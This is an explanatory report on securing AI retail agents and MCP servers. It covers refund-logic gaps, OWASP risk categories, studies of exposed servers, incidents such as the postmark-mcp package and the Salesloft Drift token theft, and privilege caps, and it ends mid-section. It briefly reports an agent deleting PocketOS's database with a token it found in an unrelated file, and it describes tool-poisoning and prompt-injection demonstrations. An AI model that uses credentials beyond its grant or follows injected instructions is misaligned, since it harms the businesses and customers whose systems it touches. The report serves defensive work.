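Policies sometimes permit workarounds by accident. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examines the τ²-bench policies clause by clause. The airline policy forbids changes to basic-economy flights, but it lets those passengers upgrade their cabin, and it lets passengers in higher cabins change flights. It doesn't specify whether a passenger may upgrade first and then change the flight, or cancel a booking and make a new one to get around a ban on changes.

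Cao found 15 gaps in the airline policy and two in the retail policy. The airline gaps affected seven of the 50 tasks. Three models averaged 37% success on those seven and 51% on the rest. Some of those "failures" were reasonable readings of an unclear rule. When the benchmark's maintainers revised the tasks, they allowed the upgrade-first route in one and refused it in another. A real airline with gaps like these in its policy would get inconsistent decisions from its agents, and customers would soon learn to ask again after a refusal.

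The two retail gaps caused no trouble because the tools closed them. Once an agent has modified an order, the order moves to a status that blocks further changes, so the agent can't make a second change even if the user argues for one. According to the airline's policy, its software does not check eligibility for cancellation or compensation. The airline's rules are also more complicated, and Cao acknowledges that two domains aren't enough to separate the effect of complicated rules from that of weak tools.

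*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) names the general problem of a workflow that passes every individual check but still breaks the policy as a whole. The returns shop is vulnerable to one of the paper's four types, the "Cumulative Sum Violation". The shop now checks that a refund doesn't exceed the price paid. A customer who bought a $40 kettle writes on Monday that the lid is cracked and gets $25 back. On Thursday she writes that the handle is loose and asks for another $25. Each request is within the 30 days and for less than $40, so both pass the checks, even though the refunds would total $50.

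| Request | Refund below the price paid? | Refunded so far | Total if paid | Running total allows it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, $25 | Yes | $0 | $25 | Yes |
| Thursday, $25 | Yes | $25 | $50 | No, only $15 remains |

With only the first check, the shop pays $50 for a $40 kettle. The customer may be honest, since the lid and handle could both be faulty. The model can't be expected to detect the overpayment, because the order lookup returns only the purchase date and price.

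To fix this, the order system stores the total refunded on each order. It pays a new refund *r* only if *R* + *r* ≤ *P*, where *R* is the total already refunded and *P* is the price paid. When it rejects a refund, it can report that $15 remains, and the assistant can offer that instead.

The system has to keep the total refunded in the order record, not in the conversation, because the second request may arrive in a new chat, or a human clerk may have paid the first refund by phone. The system must also check and update the total as a single operation. Otherwise, if two requests arrive together, it could read a total of zero for each and approve both.

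A running total doesn't catch every duplicate. If the connection drops after the shop has paid $20, the agent may not know the payment went through and may send the request again. Two payments of $20 fit within $40, so the running total would allow both. Giving each refund a unique reference lets the payment system recognise the repeat and pay only once. The total also can't show whether the lid was cracked, so the shop may still want a photograph.

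### When the customer sends an agent

A customer's shopping agent could also buy up scarce stock, copy a retailer's prices, or claim a new-customer discount repeatedly. People have long used simpler bots to do this, and OWASP's list of API risks covers this kind of abuse under API6, on sensitive business flows.

The best-documented dispute is about access to accounts. Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* reports that Amazon obtained a preliminary injunction against Perplexity over Comet, a browser with a built-in agent. The court found that Amazon would probably succeed under federal and Californian computer-fraud laws, even though users had given Comet permission to enter their accounts. The finding concerned unauthorised access, not bulk buying or misuse of discounts. Total Retail also writes that some AI platforms republish retailers' stock and prices, which gives retailers less control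 over how shoppers see them.

The evidence for bulk buying by agents is mostly hypothetical. DataDome's *How “Buy For Me” AI Agents Are Locking Up Inventory* describes an imagined agent that puts 500 units of a popular product in its baskets across several sites, so other shoppers find it out of stock. DataDome says this "isn't hypothetical", but the 500 units are an illustration, and the company sells bot protection. Published counts of shopping agents hoarding stock or abusing promotions are hard to find.

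Bain's *Agentic AI in Retail* reported that AI accounted for less than 1% of retailers' total traffic, but up to a quarter of referral traffic for some retailers. These figures suggest that AI-driven shopping was still small in scale at the time. They don't separate purchases by agents from visits by people following a chatbot's link, or honest purchases from abusive ones.

Bain's *Online Grocery* forecasts that agents will split a shopping list among several grocers and buy only the cheapest items from each. This would hurt grocers that sell milk at a loss in the hope that customers will buy their other groceries at full price. But a customer who buys only the milk hasn't broken any rule, and neither has her agent. A grocer that wants to prevent this would have to set a rule, such as a minimum order or a limit per household.

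The checks for such limits work the same whether the buyer is a person or a program. If the returns shop allows two discounted kettles per customer, it can keep a running count of purchases, just as it keeps a running total of refunds, and release goods that have sat in a basket for too long. Someone with ten accounts could still get twenty kettles unless the shop's monitoring detects that the accounts share a card or an address.

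## Which OWASP API risks do these attacks fall under?

OWASP's API Security Top 10 lists common weaknesses in APIs, including one that a shop guards against when it limits each customer to two discounted kettles. The list also applies to MCP servers. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a lesson for security testers, describes an MCP server as a web API that accepts requests from any client able to send them and can have the same flaws as any other API. Some attacks through agents closely match an entry on the list, so developers can use a remedy they already know, but others hardly fit it.

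### The 2023 edition

OWASP published its first API list in 2019 and its second in 2023. *Call for Data* (Silva, 2022) reported that the project's leaders had a 2025 edition in mind, but it does not seem to have appeared. OWASP did revise its general list for web applications in 2025, as the API security newsletter *Issue 284* noted. WSO2's guide for programmers, *OWASP API Security Top 10*, uses both the 2023 API list and the 2025 web list.

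The 2023 list relies more on expert judgement than on statistics. OWASP asked for data, but too few people responded for a useful analysis, according to Invicti's *What’s missing from the OWASP API Security Top 10 2023* (2023). The project team instead studied reports of API incidents since 2019, drew up broad categories and refined them with experts.

### What the categories mean

API1 is broken object level authorization. An object is a single record, such as an order or a shopping basket. The flaw arises when an API takes a record's ID from the caller and doesn't check whether that caller may use the record. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical API Security Risks* (2019) explains that this is extremely common because servers usually don't fully track each client's state and rely on the IDs that clients send. In one example, an attacker changes the shop name in a request to an e-commerce platform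 and reads the sales data of thousands of other shops. To prevent this, every function that uses an ID from a caller should check that the logged-in user may perform the requested action on that record.

API3, broken object property level authorization, is the same mistake at the level of a single field. For example, a customer is allowed to open her own booking, but the API also lets her see or change a field she shouldn't have access to. API5, broken function level authorization, concerns whole operations, as when an ordinary customer can call the function that edits prices. OWASP (2023) attributes API5 to complicated access policies and an unclear separation between administrative and regular functions.

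API2, broken authentication, covers attacks in which someone steals a token, or exploits a mistake in how the API checks callers' identities, and then acts as another user. The 2019 edition counts an API as vulnerable if, for example, it doesn't check whether a token is authentic or has expired.

API4 is unrestricted resource consumption. Every request uses bandwidth, processing time, memory and storage. If an API doesn't limit that use, an attacker can make the service unavailable or run up its owner's costs. The 2023 release notes, quoted in Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks*, emphasize the resources consumed more than the pace of requests.

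OWASP added API6, unrestricted access to sensitive business flows, in 2023. An API has this flaw if it offers a business flow, such as buying a ticket or posting a comment, without accounting for how excessive automated use could harm the business. ThreatX's *Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows* quotes OWASP's examples, which include buying all the stock of a popular product to resell it and reserving every available time slot. The risk depends on the business. For example, one social network may treat posts written by a script as spam, while another may encourage them.

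API10 is unsafe consumption of APIs. Developers tend to trust data from another company's API more than they trust input from users, so they check it less carefully. According to *Unsafe Consumption of APIs*, a program may be vulnerable if it:

- exchanges data with other APIs over an unencrypted channel
- doesn't properly validate and clean their data before processing it or passing it on
- follows redirections blindly
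- sets no time limit on its dealings with outside services, or no limit on the resources it spends on their responses

The other three categories matter less here. API7 covers servers that fetch a user-supplied web address without validating it, API8 covers insecure configuration, and API9 covers poor records of which APIs a company runs.

### Attacks and their closest categories

OWASP has published little that connects agent attacks with its API list. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications maps each risk to nine other frameworks, but not to the API list. Most of the matches below are therefore inferences from OWASP's definitions. The exception is bulk buying, which OWASP gives as an example of API6, although it refers to automated buying in general and not to AI agents.

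| Attack or failure | Closest category | Missing check | Fit | Who makes the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A caller presents someone else's state handle | API1 | Does this basket belong to the caller? | Close | Inference |
| A travel agent reveals other customers' bookings | API1 | Does each booking belong to the caller? | Close | Inference |
| A travel agent changes a price to $0 | API3 | May the caller change this field? | Close | Inference |
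| A server accepts a token meant for another server | API2 | Is this server the token's audience? | Close | Inference |
| A proxy reuses a user's earlier consent | API2 | Did the user approve this client? | Partial | Inference |
| A server hides a tool but still runs it for anyone | API5 | May the caller use this tool? | Close | Inference |
| A token created for web domains deletes a database | API5 | Does the token's purpose include deletion? | Partial | Inference |
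| An agent makes many unnecessary calls | API4 | Has this session used up its budget? | Partial | Inference |
| Shopping agents buy up scarce stock | API6 | Has this household reached its limit? | Close | OWASP, for automated buying in general |
| Two $25 refunds on a $40 kettle | API6 | Would the total exceed the price paid? | Partial | Inference |
| One refund on day 45 | API6 | Is the purchase less than 30 days old? | Poor | Inference |
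| A poisoned tool description redirects the agent | API10 | Has anyone reviewed what this text tells the model? | Partial | Inference |
| A stranger's bug report leads an agent to leak private files | API10 | Whose text led to this call? | Poor | Inference |

State handles fit API1 well because the client sends the server an identifier for a record. *OWASP API 2023*, a set of notes on the list, gives the common advice to use IDs stored in the session instead of IDs from the client. But MCP no longer has protocol sessions, so a server should check the handle's owner against the access token. A server without authentication can't do this, so its developer needs to fix API2 first.

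PortSwigger gives the example of a hidden tool. A server may leave an administrator's tool off the list it shows ordinary users but still run it for anyone who calls it by name. A developer might miss this when testing with an agent, because the agent normally chooses from the listed tools.

Excessive agency fits API5 less well. API5 describes a caller who uses a function without permission, whereas an agent with excessive agency has permission it shouldn't have. In the PocketOS accident, for example, the token would have passed a permission check.

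API6 covers repeated use better than it covers other broken rules. A shopping agent that claims a new-customer discount under 50 accounts is clearly using a business flow to excess. The two refunds on one kettle fit less well, since two requests in a week are hardly excessive and only their total breaks the rule. A single refund on day 45 involves no excess. It is still business-logic abuse, but limits on automated use wouldn't prevent it.

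### Why tool poisoning fits only partly

A host that passes a supplier's tool description to the model unchecked is trusting another company's data too readily, a risk that API10 covers. The usual remedy is to validate the data, which works when the data has a known format. For example, a postage price has to be a number, so code can reject anything else. A tool description is free text, and even an honest one contains instructions, so code can't reject a description just for containing them.

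Tool poisoning also causes harm in a different place. The program that receives the tool description can handle it correctly, but the text still changes what the model decides to do next. The model may then call another company's tool, whose API receives a valid request from an authorised caller. That API isn't consuming unsafe data, so it could carry out the call even if its developers had followed all of OWASP's advice on API10.

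The injection category in the 2019 edition, which covered attacks such as database injection, may be a closer match. The 2023 edition has no separate category for them. In its MCP list, OWASP compares prompt injection to these attacks. That comparison describes the cause better than API10 does, although the remedy for database injection doesn't work on a model.

### OWASP's lists for other purposes

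OWASP also publishes lists that deal more directly with business rules or AI:

| List | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Business Logic Abuse | June 2025 | Misuse of an application's business logic |
| MCP | 2025, in beta | Systems built on MCP |
| Agentic Applications | December 2025 | Models that act through tools and may keep memory between sessions |
| LLM Applications | August 2026 | Language models as components of an application |

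The refund on day 45 fits best in OWASP's Business Logic Abuse project, because the problem is a missing business rule and would be the same if a human clerk had paid the refund.

In the MCP list, MCP03 (tool poisoning) covers attacks on the tools themselves and their outputs as well as poisoned descriptions. MCP02 covers permissions that expand over time until an agent can do too much, and MCP07 covers missing checks on identity and access. MCP08 covers poor records of what agents did, which had its own entry in the 2019 API list but not in the 2023 one. The categories may still change because OWASP is collecting feedback on the beta before it publishes a final version.

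More than 100 researchers, companies and other contributors worked on the list for agentic applications, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025). A review board with members from bodies such as the US standards agency NIST and the European Commission evaluated it. The risks the project highlighted include attackers taking control of an agent's behaviour, misuse of tools, and abuse of identity and privileges. All three can occur with valid credentials, as in the GitHub demonstration.

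The third edition of the list for language-model applications came out on 3 August 2026, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Invicti explains that this list treats the model as a component of an application, while the agentic list treats it as something that takes actions. The returns assistant fits both descriptions, so the shop needs both lists.

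Prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information stayed first and second in the 2026 edition, and excessive agency rose from sixth to third. Two lower entries also apply to the returns shop. The seventh, misinformation, now covers wrong answers that lead to wrong actions, such as the refund that the assistant pays after misreading a date. The eighth, hidden context exposure, concerns text in the model's context that users aren't meant to see. SC Media reports that OWASP advises developers not to rely on this text alone to enforce a policy. A shop goes against that advice if it keeps its 30-day rule only in the assistant's instructions.

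### How votes and incidents produced the 2026 ranking

Hundreds of practitioners voted on OWASP's earlier rankings. For 2026, OWASP kept the vote but also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs that 6,639 of the records, about 86%, had enough detail for automated classifiers to assign each to a category.

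The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. The project's leaders didn't want one unusual year of data to override the judgement of so many practitioners. They considered a one-quarter weight enough to move an entry when the vote and the data were far apart.

The vote and the incident data differed most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the data. Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh. Voters put prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

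A weighted average of the two ranks would probably not have kept prompt injection in first place. It ranked first in the vote and eleventh at best in the data, so its average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti reports full agreement between the vote and the data on sensitive information disclosure. If that means it came second in both, its average would be 2, ahead of prompt injection. In that case, OWASP must have combined some other kind of score or adjusted the order by judgement.

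OWASP attributes the low number of prompt-injection incidents to a "defense effect", meaning companies work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. This is plausible, but the incident count alone can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if companies kept successful attacks quiet or if injection were less dangerous than the voters believe.

Excessive agency's third place is better supported because both the vote and the incidents supported it. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity called it the risk on which the vote and the incidents agree most clearly. The announcement also introduced the Agent Control Standard for enforcing limits on running agents. Larry Maccherone, who founded the software company Lumenize, doubts the ranking. He told ReversingLabs that a system needs enough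 agency to find and repair its own faults, and that restricting that agency can make the system less secure. His argument may apply to an agent that maintains software, but the returns assistant has no faults to repair in the payment system, so it doesn't need the authority to make repairs there.

### What a rank can tell a company

The API list's introduction, as quoted by SC Media, says the list's main purpose is to educate developers, designers and managers. The list also gives them a shared vocabulary and a set of questions to ask. For example, the shop's developers could ask the API1 question about each ID that each tool on the refund server accepts, which would be useful wherever API1 ranked on the list.

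A high rank doesn't mean that an attack is frequent, as prompt injection's first place shows. Even the incident counts don't give a rate, because nobody knows the total number of applications or tool calls. A category's rank also depends on the other categories. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth in 2026, although OWASP had widened the category. Advait Patel, a security engineer who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that it fell "because everything above it got more urgent".

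The API list also rates each risk, but the ratings leave out harm to the business. Wallarm's *OWASP API Security Top 10 for 2023 Risk Ratings* explains that OWASP considers how easy a weakness is to exploit, how common it is, how easy it is to detect, and how much technical damage it does. The main harm from API6 is to the business, for example when honest customers can't buy a product. *API6:2023 機密性の高いビジネスフローへの制限のないアクセス*, a Japanese translation of OWASP's page on the category, gives its technical impact as moderate but adds that technical damage is generally not expected. OWASP warned in 2019 that its ratings ignore the impact on a particular business and that the list was not meant to replace a company's own risk analysis. If most of a shop's losses come from improper refunds, it should start with API6 even though five other risks rank above it.

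A rank also doesn't show which defence is worth adding. Prompt injection has come first in all three editions of the LLM list, but a shop might prevent more losses by keeping a running total of refunds, which takes little code. OWASP advised developers in 2026 to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the rest of the system so that a fooled model can't do serious damage. According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders believe the incident data now supports this advice. But incident records mainly show what went wrong. Measuring how much harm a limit prevents, and how much useful work it blocks, requires testing the same agent with and without it.

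## How common are these flaws and attacks in deployed systems?

Researchers have scanned the internet, read published code and collected incident reports to find out how widespread these problems are. People often lump the results together, although they concern four different things. For the returns shop's refund server, they would be:

- The server is reachable if anyone on the internet can connect to it.
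- It is vulnerable if it has a flaw that an attacker could use, such as accepting calls without a login.
- A demonstration shows that an attack can work, usually on a system that a researcher set up.
- A confirmed attack has a real attacker and a real victim, such as a shop that lost money.

A reachable server may hold nothing worth stealing, and an attacker may never find a vulnerable one.

### Servers on the internet and in registries

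Four studies supply most of the figures. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted the servers that the company's internet scanners could reach in April 2026. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether live servers require callers to identify themselves. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) sent live servers requests designed to reveal flaws. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) examined public registries, which list servers that people can install or connect to.

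| Study | What it counted | Number | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys, April 2026 | Services that answered as MCP servers | 12,520 | 11,379 showed a stranger at least one tool |
| Zhou and colleagues | Live servers, from 28,715 candidates | 7,973 | 40.55% required no authentication |
| Padilla, July 2026 | Live servers that he could test fully | 414 of 640 | 91.8% did not use OAuth; 68 vulnerabilities |
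| Li and Gao, mid-2025 | Entries in six registries | 67,057 | 833 vulnerable servers |

Censys asked each server to list its tools but didn't run them, so some may not work. Judging by the tools' names, it found 356 e-commerce services, 43 for customer records, 36 for billing and 9 for payments. The nine payment services come closest to the shop's refund server, but a list of tools doesn't show whether the code behind them checks the amount. One server that seemed to expose a company's production credentials was most likely a honeypot, a decoy that records what attackers do. Censys' total passed 21,000 by 6 May, but it had begun scanning only on 24 April, so part of the rise probably reflects better coverage.

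Zhou and colleagues found their candidates through FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems, and kept those that answered an MCP handshake. They checked 100 of these by hand and found only one that wasn't a real MCP server, so the count is reliable. However, most of the servers in a random sample of those without authentication were tests or demonstrations. One was a company's customer-records system that its owner had meant to keep internal. Anyone who connected could read more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

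The same researchers tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. In 96.6% of them, they found flaws in the method that lets new clients register themselves, which MCP has since deprecated. But the researchers started with 2,428 OAuth servers, and their approach worked only on the 1,118 that advertised this registration method. They then dropped duplicates and servers they couldn't test, including 316 behind strict company access controls, which may well be better protected.

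Padilla's 91.8% is the share of audited servers without OAuth. His paper once refers to it as the rate of "unauthenticated servers", but some of those servers require a fixed token or key instead. In the one scan where he counted servers that required no credential, he found 106 out of 464, or 23%. He also couldn't fully test servers that rejected his first requests, which again probably left out some of the better-protected ones.

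Padilla's count of 687 tools that can run commands on the server's computer without authentication also needs confirmation. Censys had earlier published the same number for the services in its "system control" category, though the match may be a coincidence.

The 68 vulnerabilities are stronger evidence, because Padilla checked them by hand and reported them to the software's maintainers. One was in a document-search tool that passed its input to a database unsafely, and the maintainer has fixed the flaw. Padilla worked alone, and other researchers could not yet check 49 of the reports because they were still confidential when he wrote the paper.

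Li and Gao's code scanner flagged 833 servers as vulnerable, or 2.7% of the roughly 31,000 from which it extracted tools. Dividing by all 67,057 entries in their dataset would give about half that rate, but they ran the scanner on only four of the six registries. They checked 41 of the flagged servers by hand and found 4 false alarms. They also found 516 listings whose old GitHub account names were free to claim. An attacker who claimed one could replace a trusted server with a malicious one, but Li and Gao did not report that anyone had.

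The same scan found descriptions suspected of tool poisoning in 18 servers. Most were proofs of concept, such as a deliberately vulnerable server for teaching. Censys found one server with openly malicious descriptions, which also looked like a constructed example. Padilla's automated tests flagged 47 of his 414 servers for tool poisoning, but he warns that such counts are estimates. So although tool poisoning often works in the laboratory, there is little evidence of it in real use.

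### Why the rates can't be pooled

The samples overlap. Padilla drew on FOFA, Shodan and Censys among other sources, so the same server could appear in three of the four studies. The studies also count different units. Censys found 177 services at a single internet address, and several registry entries can point to the same code, which might run on thousands of machines or on none.

Differences in definition can reverse a comparison. In Padilla's scan, 91.8% of servers lacked OAuth, compared with 69.55% in Zhou and colleagues' larger sample, so Padilla's servers look less secure. But they look more secure when measured by the share that required no credential at all, which was 23% in Padilla's scan and 40.55% in Zhou and colleagues' sample.

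Studies of source code disagree even more. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) cites a study that found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers. In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) found at least one weakness in 86% of 222 servers. They combined several scanners and counted anything that matched a public catalogue of weaknesses, without testing whether an attacker could exploit it. Li and Gao's 2.7% came from a different scanner with different rules. The differences among the three rates probably reflect the scanners more than the servers.

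Servers also come and go quickly. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July 2026, 193 had disappeared three days later. This makes it hard to measure a trend by comparing studies. SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) reports that the security company Bitsight found roughly 1,000 open servers in December 2025. Zhou and colleagues found 3,233 a few months later. The number may have tripled, or they may have searched more widely.

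The largest figure in circulation, up to 200,000 vulnerable servers, is an estimate by OX Security, a company that sells software-security tools. It concerns MCP's development kits, which start a server on the user's own machine by running whatever command the configuration specifies. Anthropic called this behaviour expected and declined to change it, so developers are responsible for making sure that nobody untrusted can change the command. Because OX's figure is a vendor's upper estimate of how many servers might be at risk, it isn't comparable to counts of servers that researchers contacted or tested. It also covers attackers taking control of a computer, rather than misusing a business tool such as one that issues refunds.

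### Most recorded flaws are ordinary software flaws

Public records of vulnerabilities avoid some of these problems because each entry describes a particular flaw. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) searched CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, for records up to February 2026. It found 119 and kept 24. Most of the others were unrelated to the protocol, because "MCP" is also an abbreviation in fields such as chip packaging and industrial control.

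In 18 of the 24 cases, the software failed to check its input properly. For example, a server for managing code passed a caller's text straight into a system command. Four cases involved weak access control, and three came from gaps in the protocol itself, with some overlap between the groups. Twenty-one of the flaws are rated high or critical. He and colleagues suggest the ratings may be high because MCP servers often have privileged access to files and databases. The dataset can't show whether such flaws are becoming more common. Fourteen of the 24 are dated January 2025, largely because many records gave only a year and the researchers' software filled in the month.

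*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger set of 53 vulnerabilities across 45 servers. The team took 35 from the US National Vulnerability Database and 18 from problem reports on GitHub. In 43 of the 53, untrusted input could reach a sensitive operation, such as a database query or a system command. Both teams searched records from the same period, so adding 24 and 53 would count some flaws twice.

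Later discoveries look similar. In research it presented in 2026, Akamai found flaws in three popular servers that connect agents to databases. The flaws included database injection and missing authentication, both of which are much older than MCP.

Such a flaw could cost a shop money, because if the refund server accepts calls from anyone, an attacker doesn't need to persuade the returns assistant of anything. But these datasets contain little information about business-logic abuse. A CVE record usually describes a flaw in software that many organisations might run, while a missing 30-day check is a mistake in one shop's own system. Code scanners miss such mistakes too. The share of companies whose tools fail to enforce their rules could be far higher or lower than any of these rates.

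### Decoys, scanning and demonstrations

Honeypots can show whether attackers are looking for MCP servers. The security company GreyNoise set up three kinds: an open server, one that required a key, and one with a key left where an attacker could find it. GreyNoise saw no attacks specific to MCP, according to mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025). By the following summer, at least some people were scanning for MCP servers. *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026) reports such scans in 14 days of logs from one small web host. Scans aren't evidence of a break-in, and logs from a single host can't show how common scanning is.

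Honeypots would also miss attacks like the GitHub and Supabase demonstrations, in which a stranger's text reaches an agent through a service it already uses. Willison (2025) describes a similar demonstration by the security company Cato, in which a support ticket misleads an agent connected to Atlassian's MCP server. All three attacks depend on the agent's decision, but all three were demonstrations by researchers and had no victims.

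### A fake Postmark server

The best-known malicious MCP server is postmark-mcp, which someone published in September 2025 on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Postmark, a company that sends email for other businesses, said it had nothing to do with the package. It said the publisher "built trust over 15 versions" and then, in version 1.0.16, added code that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server.

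*Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, dates the package's first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If both dates are right, the publisher spent only two days building trust.

This was a real attack, but the agent's decisions did not contribute to it. A user asked the agent to send an email, the agent called the email tool correctly, and ordinary code inside the tool added a hidden recipient. A script with no AI would have leaked the same emails. Pinning the tool's description would not have revealed the change, because the change was in the code. A company that stayed on an earlier version of the package would have been safe.

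The number of victims is unclear. Paubox reports 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm, but that total covers every version, and a download doesn't prove that anyone sent an email with it. The Stack reports that the package was deleted after Koi Security, which had discovered the attack, contacted the developer. People who had already installed it still had to remove it themselves.

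OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, describes a package from June 2026 that imitated an MCP server for the Postgres database. The package sent out details of the user's computer as soon as someone installed it, before any agent could call a tool.

### Other customers' data at Asana

Asana, which makes project management software, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025. On 4 June it discovered a bug that could have shown one organisation's data to users in another. UpGuard (2025) quotes Asana's notice to customers, which says the bug "could have potentially exposed certain information" to other MCP users. The bug did not result from an outside attack.

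Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) gives Asana's estimate that the incident affected about 1,000 customers. The data at risk included task details, comments and uploaded files, but only within each user's permissions. Asana took the server offline the next day and planned to bring it back on 17 June, according to the status updates in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025). TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* calls the incident "a month of leaks", which would be accurate only if the bug was there from the launch and people saw data they shouldn't have. Asana's notice says only that data may have been exposed.

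Jessica Lyons noted in The Register that Asana's incident report doesn't explain the coding error. The result resembles a missing ownership check (OWASP's API1), but the exact cause isn't public. Asana attributed the fault to its server and didn't suggest that a model made a bad choice, so an agent could have asked a reasonable question and received another company's data.

Asana has since replaced that first server. Access tokens for the new MCP server work only with it, not with the rest of Asana's API. That limits what a thief could do with a stolen token, but it wouldn't by itself stop the server from mixing up two customers.

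### Stolen tokens at Salesloft

The largest of these incidents involved Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, but it did not involve MCP. Customers connect Drift to services such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records, so Drift held access tokens for a large number of companies.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's first-hand account of the thefts. Between 8 and 18 August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts. They then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. They also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens.

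The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. The following month, the site reported that 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected.

SecurityWeek reported that the investigation traced the theft to Salesloft's GitHub account, which the attackers had entered between March and June. They later reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into either system, or why it kept the tokens in Drift's cloud.

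The attackers sent their own requests to Salesforce with valid tokens, and Salesforce answered them as if they came from Drift. They did not need to deceive the chat agent, and no decision by the model contributed to the theft. The AI product mattered because companies had given it access to their data, and an ordinary program with the same tokens would have been just as useful to the attackers.

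### Cases where the agent's decision mattered

An agent's decision contributed to the deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026, which makes that incident a stronger case on this point than the fake Postgres package. However, the deletion was an accident, not an attack. The closest case to a real customer abusing an agent may be the sale of cut-price tungsten cubes in Anthropic's office shop, although Anthropic ran the shop as an experiment.

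None of the confirmed thefts above involved misleading an agent into misusing a tool it was allowed to use. The evidence for that kind of abuse still comes mainly from demonstrations and tests. Such attacks could be hard to recognise, so their absence from the confirmed thefts is limited reassurance. If the returns assistant pays $40 to someone who told it a false story, the payment looks like any other refund in the shop's records, and the shop may never investigate it. Even if the shop discovers the mistake, it has less reason to publish a report than a company that has leaked its customers' data.

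## Does limiting an agent's privileges reduce the harm?

A shop can limit the losses its returns assistant can cause, even though public records don't show how often someone will mislead the assistant. In tests, limits enforced by ordinary code stopped most attacks that tried to push an agent outside its task, usually with only a small reduction in the useful work it completed. These limits are much less effective when an agent misuses the authority its task requires.

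### Five levels of authority

Least privilege can mean more than giving an agent fewer tools. A company can limit authority at five levels, and the returns shop could use all of them:

| Level | Question | Limit in the returns shop |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which tools can the agent see? | The four it needs, without one for cancelling orders |
| Calls | May it use this tool now? | The refund tool opens after an order lookup and closes after payment |
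| Arguments | May it use these values? | The order must be the customer's own, and the refund can't exceed what remains of the price |
| Data | What may it get back? | The lookup returns the date, price and earlier refunds, but no card number |
| Delegation | What may it pass to another agent? | A helper that examines photos of damage gets the photo but not the refund tool |

Many systems limit only which tools an agent has. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) argues that common agent frameworks, by default, treat showing an agent a tool as authorizing each use of it. The paper's audit covered LangChain, LlamaIndex and the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents. All three control which tools an agent has, but developers have to add their own checks on each call and its arguments.

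A limit also fails if the agent can get around it. Yu and colleagues therefore distinguish the authority a company grants an agent from the authority the agent can gain through any credentials available to it. The PocketOS agent deleted a database with a token it had found in an unrelated file, so a careful list of its granted permissions would not have revealed the danger.

Finer limits on an agent's privileges take more work. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) notes that someone has to write comprehensive policies, and that a mistake in one can open a security hole or break a useful function. Narrow access tokens also need software to issue and replace them.

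### The largest possible loss

Suppose the refund tool accepts any order number and any amount up to $500, and the server allows 20 refunds per conversation. Every order is for one $40 kettle. If an attacker gains complete control of the model, the most the shop can lose in one conversation depends on the limits in its code:

| Limit on the refund tool | Calculation | Largest loss in one conversation |
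|---|---|---|
| Up to $500 each time, on any order | 20 × $500 | $10,000 |
| Up to the price paid, on any order | 20 × $40 | $800 |
| Up to the price paid, on one order | 1 × $40 | $40 |

Tying the cap to one order cuts the largest loss by 99.6%. For this to work, the order system has to keep the running total of refunds, and ordinary code has to fix the order number at the start of the conversation. If the model could choose the order number, an attacker could get it to issue refunds on 20 different orders.

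The cap helps even if the model is still as easy to fool. Suppose 10% of attacks succeed, and each successful attack takes the maximum. The average loss per attempted attack is $1,000 without the cap and $4 with it. To get the same average without a cap, the shop would need a model that attackers could fool only 0.04% of the time.

The shop can still lose a lot across many conversations. If it sold 2,000 kettles in the past 30 days, the cap allows up to 2,000 × $40 = $80,000 in refunds. Reaching that total would take a bad refund on every order, but the cap alone wouldn't prevent that.

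### Progent: rules for each task

The shop's cap is the same for every customer. An office assistant does a different job each time, so nobody can write all its limits in advance. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a model write the limits for each task and ordinary code enforce them:

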